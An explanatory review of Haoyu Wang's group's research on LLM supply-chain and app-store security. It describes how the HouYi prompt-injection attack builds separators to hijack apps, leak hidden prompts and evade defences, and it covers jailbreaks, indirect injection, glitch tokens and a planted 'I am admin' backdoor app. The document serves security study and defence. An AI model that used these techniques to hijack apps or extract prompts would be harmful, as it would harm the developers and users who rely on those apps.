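# Haoyu Wang's research on the security of LLM applications, app stores and the Model Context Protocol

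## Haoyu Wang's career and his view of LLMs as a software supply chain

Haoyu Wang is a professor of software security at Huazhong University of Science and Technology (HUST) in Wuhan, China. Since about 2023, he and his students have studied how attackers can exploit products that run on large language models (LLMs), the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They work mostly on the apps people build on LLMs, the stores that distribute those apps, and the code libraries, data and model files that go into them. Much other research on LLM safety focuses on whether the model itself will produce something harmful.

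According to his homepage, Wang spent a year as a visiting student at Carnegie Mellon University, received his PhD in computer science from Peking University in 2016, and became an associate professor at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications. In January 2022 he moved to HUST, where he is a full professor and leads a group called Security PRIDE, short for security, privacy and dependability in emerging software systems. The homepage lists papers, tools and committee work but no talks or interviews about AI risk, so his papers are the best guide to his views on it. DBLP, a widely used computer science bibliography, lists him as *Haoyu Wang 0001* to distinguish him from 17 other researchers with the same name. One of them works at Singapore Management University, and the two are easy to confuse because the HUST professor often publishes with colleagues in Singapore.

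Nearly all of Haoyu Wang's LLM work is joint. In this field, the person who did most of the work is usually listed first and the supervisor last. On papers led from HUST, the first author is typically Xinyi Hou, Yanjie Zhao or Shenao Wang, and Haoyu Wang is last. Shenao Wang's page, *About Me*, lists Haoyu Wang as supervisor. Hou, Zhao and Haoyu Wang, in that order, wrote the group's measurement study of six LLM app stores.

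Wang's contribution is harder to determine in papers led by Yang Liu's group at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore. DBLP lists him seventh of nine authors, with Liu last, on MasterKey, an automated method for getting chatbots to break their own safety rules. HouYi, an attack on LLM applications, came out of the same collaboration. It is less clear who led a paper on glitch tokens, vocabulary entries that make a model behave erratically, because Liu is ninth of its ten authors and Wang is last. The views in all these papers are those of a team, and it would be an overstatement to attribute those in the Singapore-led papers to Wang.

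### A method from the phone app markets

Wang studied phone apps before he turned to LLMs. Researchr's *Haoyu Wang*, a record of his conference work, lists only papers on phone apps for 2020, while its 2024 list also includes papers on chatbots from OpenAI's store and on malicious code in shared model files. His group's method stayed much the same. The group collects all the apps in a market instead of a handful of suspicious ones, then automatically checks them for copies, malware and misuse of people's data.

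In *Beyond Google Play*, Haoyu Wang, Liu and colleagues (2018) compared Google Play with 16 Android app stores in China, where Google Play is not accessible and hundreds of millions of people get their apps from other stores. In August 2017 the team ran crawlers, programs that download pages and files automatically, on 50 rented servers. Whenever a crawler found a new app in one store, it searched for the same app in the other 16 within minutes, so that differences between stores would not just reflect different download dates. The team collected descriptions of 6,267,247 apps and about 4.5 million app files, and took another 1.55 million files from an academic archive.

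To find clones, the team first looked for apps that had the same internal name but different developers' signatures. A cloner can change the internal name, so the team also compared code. It turned each app into a vector of more than 45,000 numbers recording the Android functions and services that the app uses, and computed a distance between each pair of apps A and B:

distance(A, B) = Σ|Aᵢ − Bᵢ| / Σ(Aᵢ + Bᵢ)

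Scores range from 0 for identical vectors to 1 for vectors with nothing in common. Pairs of apps with different signatures and a score of no more than 0.05 went on to a second check, which counted them as clones if they shared more than 85% of their code segments. By this measure, about 18% of apps in Google Play were clones, only slightly below the average of about 20% across all the stores.

The gap was much larger for malware. The team sent every app to VirusTotal, a service that runs more than 60 antivirus engines, and counted an app as malware if at least ten engines flagged it. About 2% of Google Play's apps met that test. The figure was above 10% in 11 of the 16 Chinese stores, and 24% in the worst. The count includes some harmless apps, since two of the ten most heavily flagged were files made for testing antivirus software. The team also checked privacy by looking for apps that requested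 permissions their code never used, and found about 65% in Google Play and 82% in the Chinese stores.

Eight months later the team crawled the stores again. Google Play had removed 84% of the flagged apps. The paper's text gives 34.51% as the highest removal rate among the Chinese stores, but its table shows 43% for the store run by the company 360. Fourteen of the 16 Chinese stores had said they inspected apps before publishing them. The group later repeated one part of this study on LLM apps, the comparison of what a store promises with what it hosts.

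### How a custom LLM app works, and where attacks enter

A phone app is program code. A custom LLM app, such as one of the "GPTs" in OpenAI's GPT Store, is a chatbot that somebody has built on a general model, mostly by writing text. Take an imaginary travel planner:

- The developer writes instructions in ordinary language. Plan trips within the user's budget, recommend hotels from the attached list, never book without asking.
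- The hotel list is a knowledge file, which the developer uploads.
- A connection to an outside booking service lets the app look up rooms and make reservations. OpenAI calls such a connection an action.
- The model belongs to OpenAI, and the developer cannot inspect it.

A user asks for a three-day trip to Lisbon for under 600 euros. The platform combines the instructions, the relevant part of the hotel list and the user's message into one prompt and sends it to the model. The model returns either an answer or a request to call the booking service. If it returns a request, the platform makes the call, adds the service's reply to the prompt and runs the model again. An LLM-integrated application is any product that wraps a user's input in its own prompt in this way and uses the model's output.

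The model receives everything as one stream of text, and nothing in the stream reliably separates instructions from data. In a prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by supplying text that the model follows in place of the developer's instructions. In a direct injection, the attacker types the text into the app, for example telling the travel planner to forget its rules and print its hidden instructions. In an indirect injection, the text arrives in content that the app fetches. For example, a dishonest hotel owner could add a line to the hotel's online description telling any assistant to recommend that hotel and to include the traveller's passport number in the next request, and a traveller who has done nothing unusual may never find out.

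A jailbreak instead tries to get around the safety training that the company behind the model gave it. For example, a user who wants help forging a visa might present the request as a scene for a novel. The developer's instructions may not mention forgery at all.

A poisoned component is compromised before the user types anything. The booking service might use a code library that steals card numbers, or the model might contain a backdoor, a hidden trigger that switches on behaviour chosen by the attacker. The categories overlap. If somebody tampers with the hotel list by adding commands, the list is both a poisoned component and the carrier of an indirect injection.

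### The supply chain agenda

The LLM supply chain is everything that a product like the travel planner depends on. *Large Language Model Supply Chain* (Shenao Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) maps this chain and lists its open research problems. Haoyu Wang is the paper's last and corresponding author. The paper divides the chain into three layers (infrastructure, foundation models and applications) and five parts. The first three parts below belong to infrastructure.

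| Part | What it includes | Main security problem | Example or mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computational resources | Chips, servers, cloud platforms, systems for training across many machines | A flaw low down gives an attacker control over whatever runs above it | A flaw in the management controller of an Nvidia server let attackers run code without logging in |
| Toolchain | AI frameworks such as PyTorch, tools for preparing data and compressing models | One flawed library endangers every model and app that uses it | A flaw in the Keras framework let attackers inject code |
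| Datasets | Text, program code, images and other training material | Poisoning: corrupted examples weaken a model or plant a backdoor | Attackers can corrupt data in storage, during processing or in distribution |
| Models | Training, testing, release and maintenance | Shared model files can hide malicious code or backdoors | A service on the model-sharing site Hugging Face that converts model files was open to manipulation |
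| Applications | Chatbots and agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision | Prompt injection, leaked prompts, misuse of outside functions, agents that gain more control than anyone intended | Attackers can exhaust an app's resources by flooding it with function calls |

Formally, the chain is a system S = (C, D), where C is the set of components and D is the set of dependencies between them. Shenao Wang and colleagues list nine kinds of dependency, such as dataset to model, model to model (when someone builds a new model from an old one) and model to application. A bias in one widely used dataset can therefore pass into several models, and from each of them into many apps. They argue that the chain should be studied as a whole because a check on any single model will miss problems that come from upstream.

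Ordinary software has a partial remedy in the software bill of materials, which lists every component in a product. When a library turns out to be flawed, users can check whether they have it. Shenao Wang and colleagues want the same for models, but explain why it will be difficult. Developers often keep their training code private. Model files are so large that comparing them takes enormous resources, so there is no low-compute equivalent of the comparison that found cloned Android apps in 2018. Watermarks can show who owns a model, but an outsider may be unable to detect them.

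The agenda has good evidence for weak points in individual parts, since the paper cites specific, publicly catalogued flaws. The chain reaction is more of an argument than a finding, and the paper lists measuring how risk spreads from model to model as an unsolved problem. None of the nine dependencies runs from one application to another, or from outside content into an application, and those are the routes that matter most for the travel planner's booking service and for indirect injection. The paper discusses both dangers in its chapter on applications, separately from the formal scheme.

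The authors also describe the supply chain view as a superset of responsible AI, the study of fairness, transparency and accountability. That seems too strong, because whether anyone should deploy a system at all is not a question about its components. Their treatment of alignment, the problem of making a model's aims match human intentions, is also loose. They use "outer alignment" to mean behaviour that fits society's norms, whereas alignment researchers usually mean that the training objective captures what the designers want.

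Other researchers took up the idea. The survey *Lifting the Veil on the Large Language Model Supply Chain* (2024) counts the agenda among the first on its subject, and concentrates on which people and components each risk affects. In November 2024, Hu, Xie and colleagues published a separate security agenda under nearly the same title, *Large Language Model Supply Chain*. Data followed more slowly. In July 2025, *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications* still reported a lack of benchmarks for systematic work, and offered a dataset of real applications and their dependencies to fill the gap.

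The HUST group's position became sharper in *SoK* (2025), a study with the AI security lab of the company 360. Shenao Wang, Zhao and colleagues criticized research for concentrating on content safety, including jailbreaks and backdoors, and overlooking flaws in the underlying software. Haoyu Wang is again the last author, and the paper is probably the plainest statement of what he thinks the field gets wrong. In *MalSkills* (2026), the group extended the supply chain idea to skills, packages of instructions and code that people add to an AI agent.

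### What carries over from phone app stores

In the second agenda paper, *LLM App Store Analysis*, Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025) went through the established research topics on phone app stores and asked how each applies to stores for LLM apps. Haoyu Wang was again the last and corresponding author. They submitted the paper in April 2024 and reported that the GPT Store had more than three million apps. The paper is a research plan and does not measure any attacks. Its popularity figures show that the stores were large, but they can't be used to rank the stores because they mix numbers of apps, monthly visits and downloads.

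The analogy holds best for marketplace fraud. In both LLM stores and phone app stores, fraudsters publish fake apps under familiar names, use bots to inflate ratings and post spam reviews. Names, ratings and reviews are public in both, so much of the existing detection work should transfer, although Zhao and colleagues note that fraudsters can now use LLMs to write fake reviews. Actions resemble the third-party libraries inside phone apps. If a booking service handles data carelessly, users of any app connected to it are exposed.

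It works much less well for the app itself. The travel planner has plain-language instructions in place of source code. An Android app has to call Android's functions by their fixed names, and its file carries a developer's signature; the 2018 clone detector relied on both. Someone who copies the travel planner can reword every instruction and get much the same behaviour, while two honest developers might independently write almost the same three lines. Outsiders often cannot see the instructions either. Zhao and colleagues suggest searching for duplicated prompt patterns, which would catch lazy copying but probably not a paraphrase.

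The other difficulty is that an LLM app's behaviour can vary. A phone app is a file that an analyst can download, take apart and test repeatedly, although some load extra code after installation, which the 2018 team acknowledged its tools could not follow. An LLM app composes a new reply each time, and developers can adjust how much the replies vary through a setting called temperature. The platform may also replace the underlying model, which can change the app without any action by its developer. A test that finds no problems is therefore weaker evidence that an app is safe. If an app gives a harmful reply in 1% of conversations, and conversations are independent, a reviewer who tries 50 has about a 60% chance of seeing nothing wrong. Reducing that chance below 5% takes about 300 conversations.

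Zhao and colleagues advise store managers to require a security checklist with each submission, give developers automatic scanning tools, and apply stricter review to apps that handle sensitive data. They also want stores to keep monitoring apps after publication, because an app may break the rules only partway through a conversation. Stores that do this will have to decide how many bad replies, out of how many conversations, justify removing an app.

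## Prompt injection and glitch tokens: attacks through a model's input

By mid-2023, many companies were selling products built on OpenAI's models, and people had published tricks for hijacking such products. It was unclear how well the tricks worked on commercial apps. In *Prompt Injection attack against LLM-integrated Applications* (2023), Liu, Deng and colleagues tried these tricks on ten apps, found that they mostly failed, and built a stronger attack called HouYi. Yi Liu of Nanyang Technological University is the first author, and Haoyu Wang is ninth of eleven authors.

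Much the same team studied jailbreaks. *MasterKey* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2023) presented an automated method that worked on several commercial chatbots. The Wang from HUST who co-wrote *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2023), another jailbreak study from the Singapore group, is Kailong Wang, not Haoyu Wang.

### Why the known attacks failed

For the pilot, the HouYi team picked ten apps from SuperTools, an online directory of LLM products. They chose two from each of five categories: chatbots, writing assistants, coding assistants, business analysis and creative writing. The team tested three known kinds of injection: adding a command to the input, breaking up the prompt with formatting characters, and telling the model to ignore what came before. They tried each kind five times with each of three harmless test questions.

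Seven apps never gave way. Two of the other three were general chatbots, which answer any question anyway. The third was a web page builder that produced a page containing the requested phrase, which is roughly its job. Liu and colleagues traced the failures to three features of the apps:

- Many apps treat the user's input as data. One of them, which the paper calls DecisionAI, rewords whatever the user enters as a decision and lists its pros and cons. When the team entered a command, the app analysed the command.
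- Some apps accept or display only text in a certain format. Once the researchers asked the web page builder for output in a format it could display, an attack that had failed could succeed. The model had been open to attack all along, and the interface had hidden it.
- Some apps work in several steps, with a time limit on each. If an injected request takes the model too long, the user sees an error or nothing at all.

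The format rules and time limits were side effects of product design, and an attacker who learns about them can plan around them. Getting the model to treat data as a command was harder.

### How HouYi works

The central idea comes from SQL injection, an old attack on websites that use databases. A vulnerable website builds a command in SQL, the language of database commands, by pasting a visitor's text, such as a name to look up, between quotation marks. If the visitor types a quotation mark, the name ends early, and the database reads whatever follows as part of the command.

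A prompt has no character that reliably ends the developer's part, so HouYi looks for wording that leads the model to treat the earlier task as finished. The comparison with SQL injection is weaker for defence, because programmers can prevent that attack by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, but a prompt has no such separation.

A HouYi injection has three components. The framework is an ordinary request of the kind the app expects, which keeps the app working normally. The separator marks a break between that request and what follows. The disruptor is the attacker's real request, phrased to fit the length and format that the app can display. In an attack on DecisionAI, the framework was a question about whether to do a PhD, and the app listed advice on phishing emails where it would normally list advantages.

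The new part is the separator, which the team built from formatting characters, a change of language, or a sentence that refers to the app's own task and ends it. When they ran HouYi with one kind of separator at a time, it found the fewest vulnerable apps with formatting characters and the most with task-specific sentences. The change of language worked on one app that neither of the others could exploit.

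HouYi automates the search and needs only an ordinary user's access to the app and its documentation. It sends the app some example questions and records the answers. From this record, an LLM infers what the app is for, what kind of question it expects and what format it uses. HouYi then generates an injection whose disruptor is a simple question with a known answer, and an LLM judges whether the attack worked. HouYi changes the framework and the kind of separator until an attack succeeds, then reuses both with different disruptors for other purposes.

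### What it did to 36 apps

The team added 26 apps from the same directory and set HouYi five goals: reveal the app's hidden prompt, write unrelated code, add a phrase to the answer, write spam, and ask users for personal details. They ran each attack five times and checked the results by hand. HouYi succeeded at least once against 31 of the 36 apps, or 86.1%. Against 27 of those, every attack that applied to the app worked all five times. Ten vendors confirmed the problem, including Notion, whose writing and note-taking product had more than 20 million users.

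Five apps resisted the attacks. According to Liu and colleagues, three of them ran on specialised models built for tasks such as storytelling or customer service. A fourth parsed and reformatted the model's output so many times that simple attacks failed. The fifth combined an LLM with a text-to-speech model, and the researchers thought a more carefully designed attack might still work on it.

The paper details two kinds of harm. One is prompt leaking, in which the attacker obtains the developer's hidden instructions and can use them to copy the product. This worked on 13 apps, including Writesonic, a writing assistant with over 200,000 active users. Its model was instructed to favour the company and to present its products as the best choice in any comparison. The team built a copy from the leaked prompt and reported that it answered much like the original. The only test question they quote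 is what the capital of the United States is, which almost any chatbot would answer in the same way.

A model asked for its prompt may invent one, so confirmation from Writesonic's developers is better evidence of a leak than the model's output alone. Of the 13 apps with apparent leaks, nine belonged to vendors that confirmed a vulnerability. The other four leaks are unconfirmed, so those prompts may have been invented.

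In prompt abuse, the attacker uses the app as free access to the model behind it and the developer pays the bill. The team estimated the cost for Parea, a free tool that rewrites users' questions to get better answers from ChatGPT:

- 90,000 tokens a minute at $0.002 per 1,000 tokens costs $0.18 a minute (tokens are the pieces of text by which model providers charge).
- A day has 1,440 minutes, so the bill comes to $259.20 a day.

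This figure is closer to an upper limit than a forecast, since it assumes that attackers keep the service running at that rate around the clock and that Parea never notices. The paper also mentions losses in the millions of dollars. If all 31 apps lost money at Parea's rate for a year, the total would be about $2.9 million.

### How far the result reaches

The 86.1% figure describes 36 apps from one directory, selected because they were available and used an LLM, so it is not an estimate for LLM products in general. Some of the successes may also be less serious than they sound. The pilot did not count the two chatbots as convincing successes, because chatbots are meant to answer questions. Yet both are among the 31 apps counted as vulnerable, partly because they wrote code on request.

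A bigger restriction is that the attacker in this study is the app's own user, so the main victim is the developer, who loses a prompt or pays for computing. Liu and colleagues explicitly exclude attacks that poison outside content, so the experiments do not cover indirect injections like the dishonest hotel owner's, where the victim is the traveller.

The team also tested six defences that a developer could add without changing the model:

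- warn the model in the prompt that the input may be hostile
- put the user's input before the developer's instructions
- enclose the input between two random strings of characters
- put instructions both before and after the input
- wrap the input in labelled tags
- have a separate LLM check the input for attacks

The paper reports, based on manual inspection, that HouYi could get around all six defences. It gives no success rates, so it's unclear how many attacks each defence stopped. The experiment does support the conclusion that developers shouldn't rely on any one of them alone. A later survey, *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), similarly found that text-level defences are efficient but give no robust guarantee against sophisticated attacks.

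### Prompt injection in late 2026

Liu and colleagues warned that their findings might stop being reproducible as apps and models changed, but researchers still use HouYi as a reference point. *PIAtlas* (2026), which breaks injections into elementary techniques, includes HouYi's separators in its scheme.

Suri and McCrae (2025), in *Securing Large Language Models (LLMs) from Prompt Injection Attacks*, used a modified HouYi to test a defence called JATMO. Chat models are normally trained to follow instructions. JATMO takes a model without that training and teaches it a single task, in the hope that it will treat any command in the input as more text. The task in this test was summarising reviews of beauty products.

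Suri and McCrae sent each model 72 injections for each of two goals. A version of GPT-3.5 Turbo trained on the same reviews obeyed all of them, while three JATMO models obeyed between about 10% and 25%. Models that wrote better summaries were easier to hijack. However, GPT-3.5 wrote the reference summaries and so had an advantage in matching them, which weakens the evidence for a trade-off between summary quality and resistance to injection. The JATMO models had at most 7 billion parameters, so the result is weak evidence about today's leading systems.

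For those, the nearest equivalent to HouYi's attacks is a test of whether a user can override the developer's instructions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.99% of such attempts. That figure is an average over individual queries, whereas the HouYi study counted an app as vulnerable after one successful attack. OpenAI also trained the model against an automated attacker of the same family as the one used in the test. Even with these differences, the result is a very large change from 2023.

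Indirect injection has become the more pressing problem because agents now read emails, web pages and code for people. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and every model failed against some of them. In most scenarios, entrants had to get the agent to take a harmful action without revealing the attack in its final reply.

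Most published figures for newer models come from their developers. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5's largest agentic safety gains over Opus 4.8 were in resisting prompt injection. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives the numbers, and VentureBeat reported numbers for the earlier Opus 4.6.

| Source | Test | Model | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
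| Dziemian and colleagues | Public competition, single attempts | 13 models | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.5) to 8.5% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| VentureBeat | Agent using a graphical interface, no added safeguards | Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% on one attempt, 78.6% within 200 |
| The Decoder | Gray Swan test, 15 attempts | Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| The Decoder | Gray Swan test, 15 attempts | Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
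| OpenAI | Gray Swan benchmark, 15 attempts | GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% |
| OpenAI | Gray Swan benchmark, 15 attempts | GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% |

Each developer's newer model did better than its predecessor. Comparisons between Anthropic's results and OpenAI's are less reliable because the security company Gray Swan updates its collection of attacks, so the two tests may have used different ones.

Whether an attack succeeds depends heavily on the setting and the number of attempts. Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but in the graphical interface, even with safeguards on, attackers succeeded within 200 attempts 57.1% of the time. Opus 5 had no failures in 129 browser scenarios. The competition probably overstates the everyday danger of a single attempt, because entrants could see the conversation and knew which action to trigger. Real attackers rarely know that much,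 but unlike the entrants, they aren't limited to a single turn.

A low attack success rate on a fixed set of attacks can also be misleading. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) describe how researchers in 2025 adapted their attacks to twelve defences that had blocked almost every attempt, and raised the success rate above 90%. When Kurakin, Karande and colleagues ran their own tests at Google DeepMind, a stronger automated attacker could reliably get models to follow planted instructions, including models that had looked robust on public benchmarks. The planted instructions asked for harmless actions, and the Gemini models ran without the protections Google adds outside the model, so attacks on a finished product might succeed less often.

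Defences now go beyond the wording of prompts. Kurakin and colleagues describe work on training models to resist injections, building filters to detect them, and designing the agent around the model according to ordinary security principles. The last approach seems the most promising for high-stakes uses, because it doesn't have to assume that the model will always recognise an attack. OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, and later evidence doesn't contradict this.

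### Glitch tokens

A model's input can also cause trouble when nobody is attacking. Before an LLM processes text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which may be words, parts of words or runs of punctuation. The model represents each token as a list of numbers called an embedding. Glitch tokens are tokens that make a model behave erratically. A common explanation is that the string appeared often in the text used to build the tokenizer's vocabulary, but too rarely in the model's training data for the model to learn what it means.

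In *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) asked OpenAI's text-davinci-003 about "Nitrome", a British game studio, and it answered sensibly. But when they removed a space so that "TheNitrome" became a single token, the model talked about curry. Yuxi Li of HUST and Yi Liu share first authorship of the paper, which appeared at the software engineering conference FSE 2024.

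The team tested seven models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, whose three tokenizers have 182,517 tokens between them. They asked each model to repeat a token, spell it out and count its characters. The glitch score of a token t is

C(t) = −(repeat + spell + count)

where each term is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A token that passes every test scores −3. The team called anything scoring −2 or more a glitch token, so a single failure was enough. They found 7,895, about 4% of the total, and sorted them by hand into five types.

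| Type | Example | Share of glitch tokens in GPT-4 | Share in Llama 2 (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common words run together | ByPrimaryKey | 2.9% | 20.0% |
| Letters that form no word | davidjl | 6.3% | 27.4% |
| Only punctuation or symbols | A run of brackets and quotation marks | 47.6% | 5.0% |
| Letters mixed with symbols | \GeneratedValue | 34.8% | 1.9% |
| Contains characters outside basic English text | réalis | 8.4% | 45.6% |

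The symptoms also fell into five groups: misspelling the token, declining the task, giving an unrelated answer, repeating the question, and producing random characters. Which tokens are glitch tokens depends on the model as well as the tokenizer, so a developer can't safely reuse a list made for another model. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 use the same tokenizer but shared only 65% of their glitch tokens, and two sizes of Llama 2 shared only 34%.

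Testing every token is slow, so the team built a faster detector, GlitchHunter. It relies on their observation that glitch tokens tend to have similar embeddings and so lie close together:

1. Link each token to the 50 tokens with the nearest embeddings, giving closer pairs a stronger link.
2. Divide this network into clusters of closely linked tokens.
3. Test a random 5% of the tokens in each cluster, and keep the clusters where glitch tokens turn up.
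4. Rebuild the network from the tokens that remain, and repeat until no more clusters drop out.

On eight open models, an average of 99.44% of the tokens that GlitchHunter flagged were real glitch tokens, but it found only 63.20% of all glitch tokens, with a range of 45% to 80% across models. The paper reports an average running time of about 73 minutes, 80% less than the 365 minutes a full search takes. However, its figures for the eight models average about 83 minutes, which is 77% less. For models of this size, a developer with six hours could run the full search and find every glitch token.

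Glitch tokens matter most where a model has to handle text exactly. Names like ByPrimaryKey occur in program code, and a coding assistant that cannot repeat one correctly may break a program without the user noticing. Glitch tokens can also raise costs because they drew longer replies, averaging 199 tokens against 59 for normal tokens. One string of punctuation made text-davinci-003 insult the user. Li and colleagues warn that attackers could exploit such weaknesses, but they don't demonstrate an attack.

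They also report that glitch tokens make up more than 2% of the text in three widely used datasets of chatbot conversations and training examples. That figure probably overstates the problem, because a token counts as a glitch token if it fails a single test. For the model Vicuna-13B, the glitch tokens include "doesn", the first part of "doesn't", which a model may struggle to spell in isolation but still use correctly in a sentence. The examples of symptoms also include GPT-4's refusal to repeat an offensive word, although the paper's definition is meant to exclude refusals on safety grounds.

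Haoyu Wang was also the last of nine authors on *GlitchProber*, a follow-up from later in 2024 on detecting and reducing glitch tokens. In October 2026, *GlitchPatch* proposed a repair that changes how the troublesome text is split into tokens and leaves the model itself unchanged.

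## What a survey of 786,036 LLM apps found

The HouYi study covered 36 apps from one directory. In *On the (In)Security of LLM App Stores* (IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, 2025), Hou, Zhao and Wang tried to survey whole stores, as the group had earlier done with phone apps. Over five months they collected data on 786,036 custom LLM apps from six stores: OpenAI's GPT Store; FlowGPT, where people share chatbots and prompts; Quora's Poe; ByteDance's Coze and Cici; and Character.AI, which specialises in fictional characters.

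All six stores had terms of service, but Coze and Cici had no usage guidelines for developers, and FlowGPT's privacy policy was incomplete. OpenAI and Coze said they regularly reviewed apps and promptly removed those that broke the rules.

### Most instructions were out of reach

Most developers keep their apps' instructions private, and the team obtained them for only 57,317 apps, or 7.29%. On FlowGPT and Poe, many developers had chosen to publish them. The GPT Store doesn't show them, so the team prompted apps to reveal them, discarded refusals and checked whether the answers were consistent. This technique is called prompt leaking, and as in the HouYi study, the instructions it produces may be fabricated.

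| Store | Apps collected | Instructions obtained | Description didn't match instructions | Flagged for "malicious intent" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Store | 663,119 | 22,961 | 30.40% | 3.19% |
| Coze | 51,918 | 1,491 | Not compared | 0% |
| FlowGPT | 34,345 | 24,983 | 33.59% | 54.28% |
| Poe | 16,544 | 6,063 | 52.85% | 20.32% |
| Cici | 13,060 | 0 | Not compared | No instructions to check |
| Character.AI | 7,050 | 1,819 | 16.17% | 25.78% |

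FlowGPT supplied 4% of the apps but 44% of the instructions, so it heavily influences the overall results. The Character.AI figures are also skewed, because the team found apps there by searching for 232 keywords associated with harmful content.

### Misleading descriptions and excess data

Hou and colleagues sorted the risks into three layers. The first, "abusive potential", covers apps that may mislead users or mishandle their data. The team used Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, to score how well each of 44,549 apps' descriptions matched its instructions, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for full agreement. About 34.6%, or 15,414 apps, scored below 0.6. The figure in the 2024 preprint was 15,146 because that version did not yet include 1,657 apps from Character.AI.

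Some of the mismatches were malicious. The description of "New AI", an app on FlowGPT, was a vague greeting, but its instructions told it to accept dangerous requests, including requests for ransomware. Many other apps had missing information or details that didn't match. For example, the instructions for "Book Summary" consisted only of the word "hello".

Hou and colleagues stress that 56.97% of the mismatched apps also had harmful content. Part of the reason is that more than half of the mismatched apps came from FlowGPT, which has a high rate of harmful content overall. If the mismatched apps had harmful content only at their stores' overall rates, the figure would be about 35%. A mismatch therefore seems to be a warning sign, but a weaker one than it appears from the 57% alone.

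The team also examined 5,767 actions (connections to outside services), all from the GPT Store. It extracted the types of data mentioned in each action's technical description and compared them with the privacy policies. By this measure, 1,688 actions (29.27%) collected sensitive data that the policies didn't declare. Documents, countries and email addresses were the most common types. Only three actions involved credit card numbers.

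The action with the most undeclared data types belonged to the US National Park Service. The team listed it as over-collecting data including videos, photos, coordinates and passport data. The agency seems more likely to send people photos and coordinates than to collect them, and the method may have confused the two. It is safer to treat the 29% as the share of actions that deserve a closer look.

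The reputation of a developer's web domain may be a better guide to malicious apps than Hou and colleagues conclude. The team scanned developers' domains with VirusTotal, which marked 677 of them as malicious or suspicious. Only 2.49% of the 4,264 apps from those domains had malicious intent, so the team judged domain reputation unreliable. But almost all these domains came from the GPT Store, and the team had instructions for very few of that store's apps and could not judge the rest properly. Only about 0.11% of all GPT Store apps were classed as malicious. If the team counted both groups in the same way, apps from the flagged domains were about 20 times more likely to be classed as malicious.

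### "Malicious intent" mostly means adult or violent content

For the second layer, the team ran two detectors over the 57,317 sets of instructions. Llama 3 scored each set for 14 kinds of harmful content, such as hate, self-harm and gambling, and flagged it if the scores added up to at least 0.6. The other detector flagged an app if its instructions contained at least two words from ToxicDict, a dictionary of 31,783 words in eight languages. The team compiled the dictionary from store policies and public word lists, then used GPT-4o to expand and translate it.

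The model flagged 23,505 apps and the dictionary flagged 23,985. Both flagged 15,996 apps, 27.91% of those examined, and the team classed these as having malicious intent.

The conference's reviewers warned that the detectors could produce false positives and false negatives, and that attackers might learn to evade them. The authors replied that requiring both detectors to agree reduces errors, and that the results were 92.51% accurate in a manual check of 374 apps. They had not seen much evasion and left it for future work.

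That addresses misclassified text but not the problem with the label. The leading categories were sexual content, violence and profanity, and the most frequent dictionary matches included "love", "intimate" and "power". Llama 3 could filter out harmless uses, such as an instruction to avoid violent content. But both detectors could correctly flag a romance chatbot for sexual instructions even though its users may have wanted that content.

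FlowGPT allows adult content if developers label it. The team had instructions for 11,462 apps labelled this way and found malicious intent in 77.86% of them, or about 8,900. If the team used the same test to reach its total of 15,996 "malicious" apps, more than half of that total were openly labelled adult apps on a store that permits them. FlowGPT accounts for 13,562 of the 15,996. The rate across the other stores is about 7.5%.

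The evidence on knowledge files is much weaker. The team identified 192,714 of them in the GPT Store but could download only CSV files, and obtained 559. It checked these with ToxicDict and VirusTotal, found malicious content in 198, and concluded that knowledge files can carry malware. The paper doesn't report how many of the 198 were flagged by VirusTotal. A long spreadsheet can easily contain two words from ToxicDict, so the 35% rate is poor evidence of malware.

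### Apps that complied with harmful requests

In the third layer, the team tested whether suspect apps would help with an attack when asked directly. It searched the 31,494 apps that at least one detector had flagged for 232 keywords, then sent the matching apps requests in five areas: malware, phishing, data theft, disinformation and denial-of-service attacks, which overwhelm a website with traffic. One prompt asked for a phishing email from a company's IT department. The team used five prompts for each area and tried each up to three times.

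The team also tested whether the output worked. It ran malware in an isolated environment, tried phishing on test accounts and aimed denial-of-service code at its own server. It counted 616 apps as effective in at least one area, including 198 for malware and 28 for phishing. The team described ten randomly chosen apps in detail. One complied with every request, while others managed only two of the five areas.

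Hou and colleagues call these "apps with backdoors", but the preprint's term, "exploitable vulnerabilities", fits better because a backdoor is normally a hidden trigger and these apps responded to open requests. The clearest backdoor in the study was in an app the researchers built themselves, a supposed task manager that gave the addresses of phishing websites to anyone who typed "I am admin". They published it in the GPT Store and deleted it after the experiment.

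It is also unclear how much the apps contributed to the harm. If the model behind an app will write a phishing email for anyone, the app's compliance is weak evidence about its developer. Hou and colleagues recognised this problem for adversarial prompts, attributed it to weak safety training in the underlying models, and set it aside. They argue that their ordinary prompts reveal weaknesses in the apps themselves. That would follow only if the underlying models, without the apps, refused the same prompts, and the paper reports no such comparison.

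### What the removals prove

The team reported 2,587 potentially problematic apps to the GPT Store, and 1,643 of them (64%) were gone by the time it submitted the paper.

Apps also disappear for other reasons. During the crawl, 5,462 apps vanished, about 0.7% of the collection, and the team thought only 132 of them had probably broken a policy. Ordinary turnover is therefore very unlikely to explain a loss of 64%, so the reports probably prompted most of the removals.

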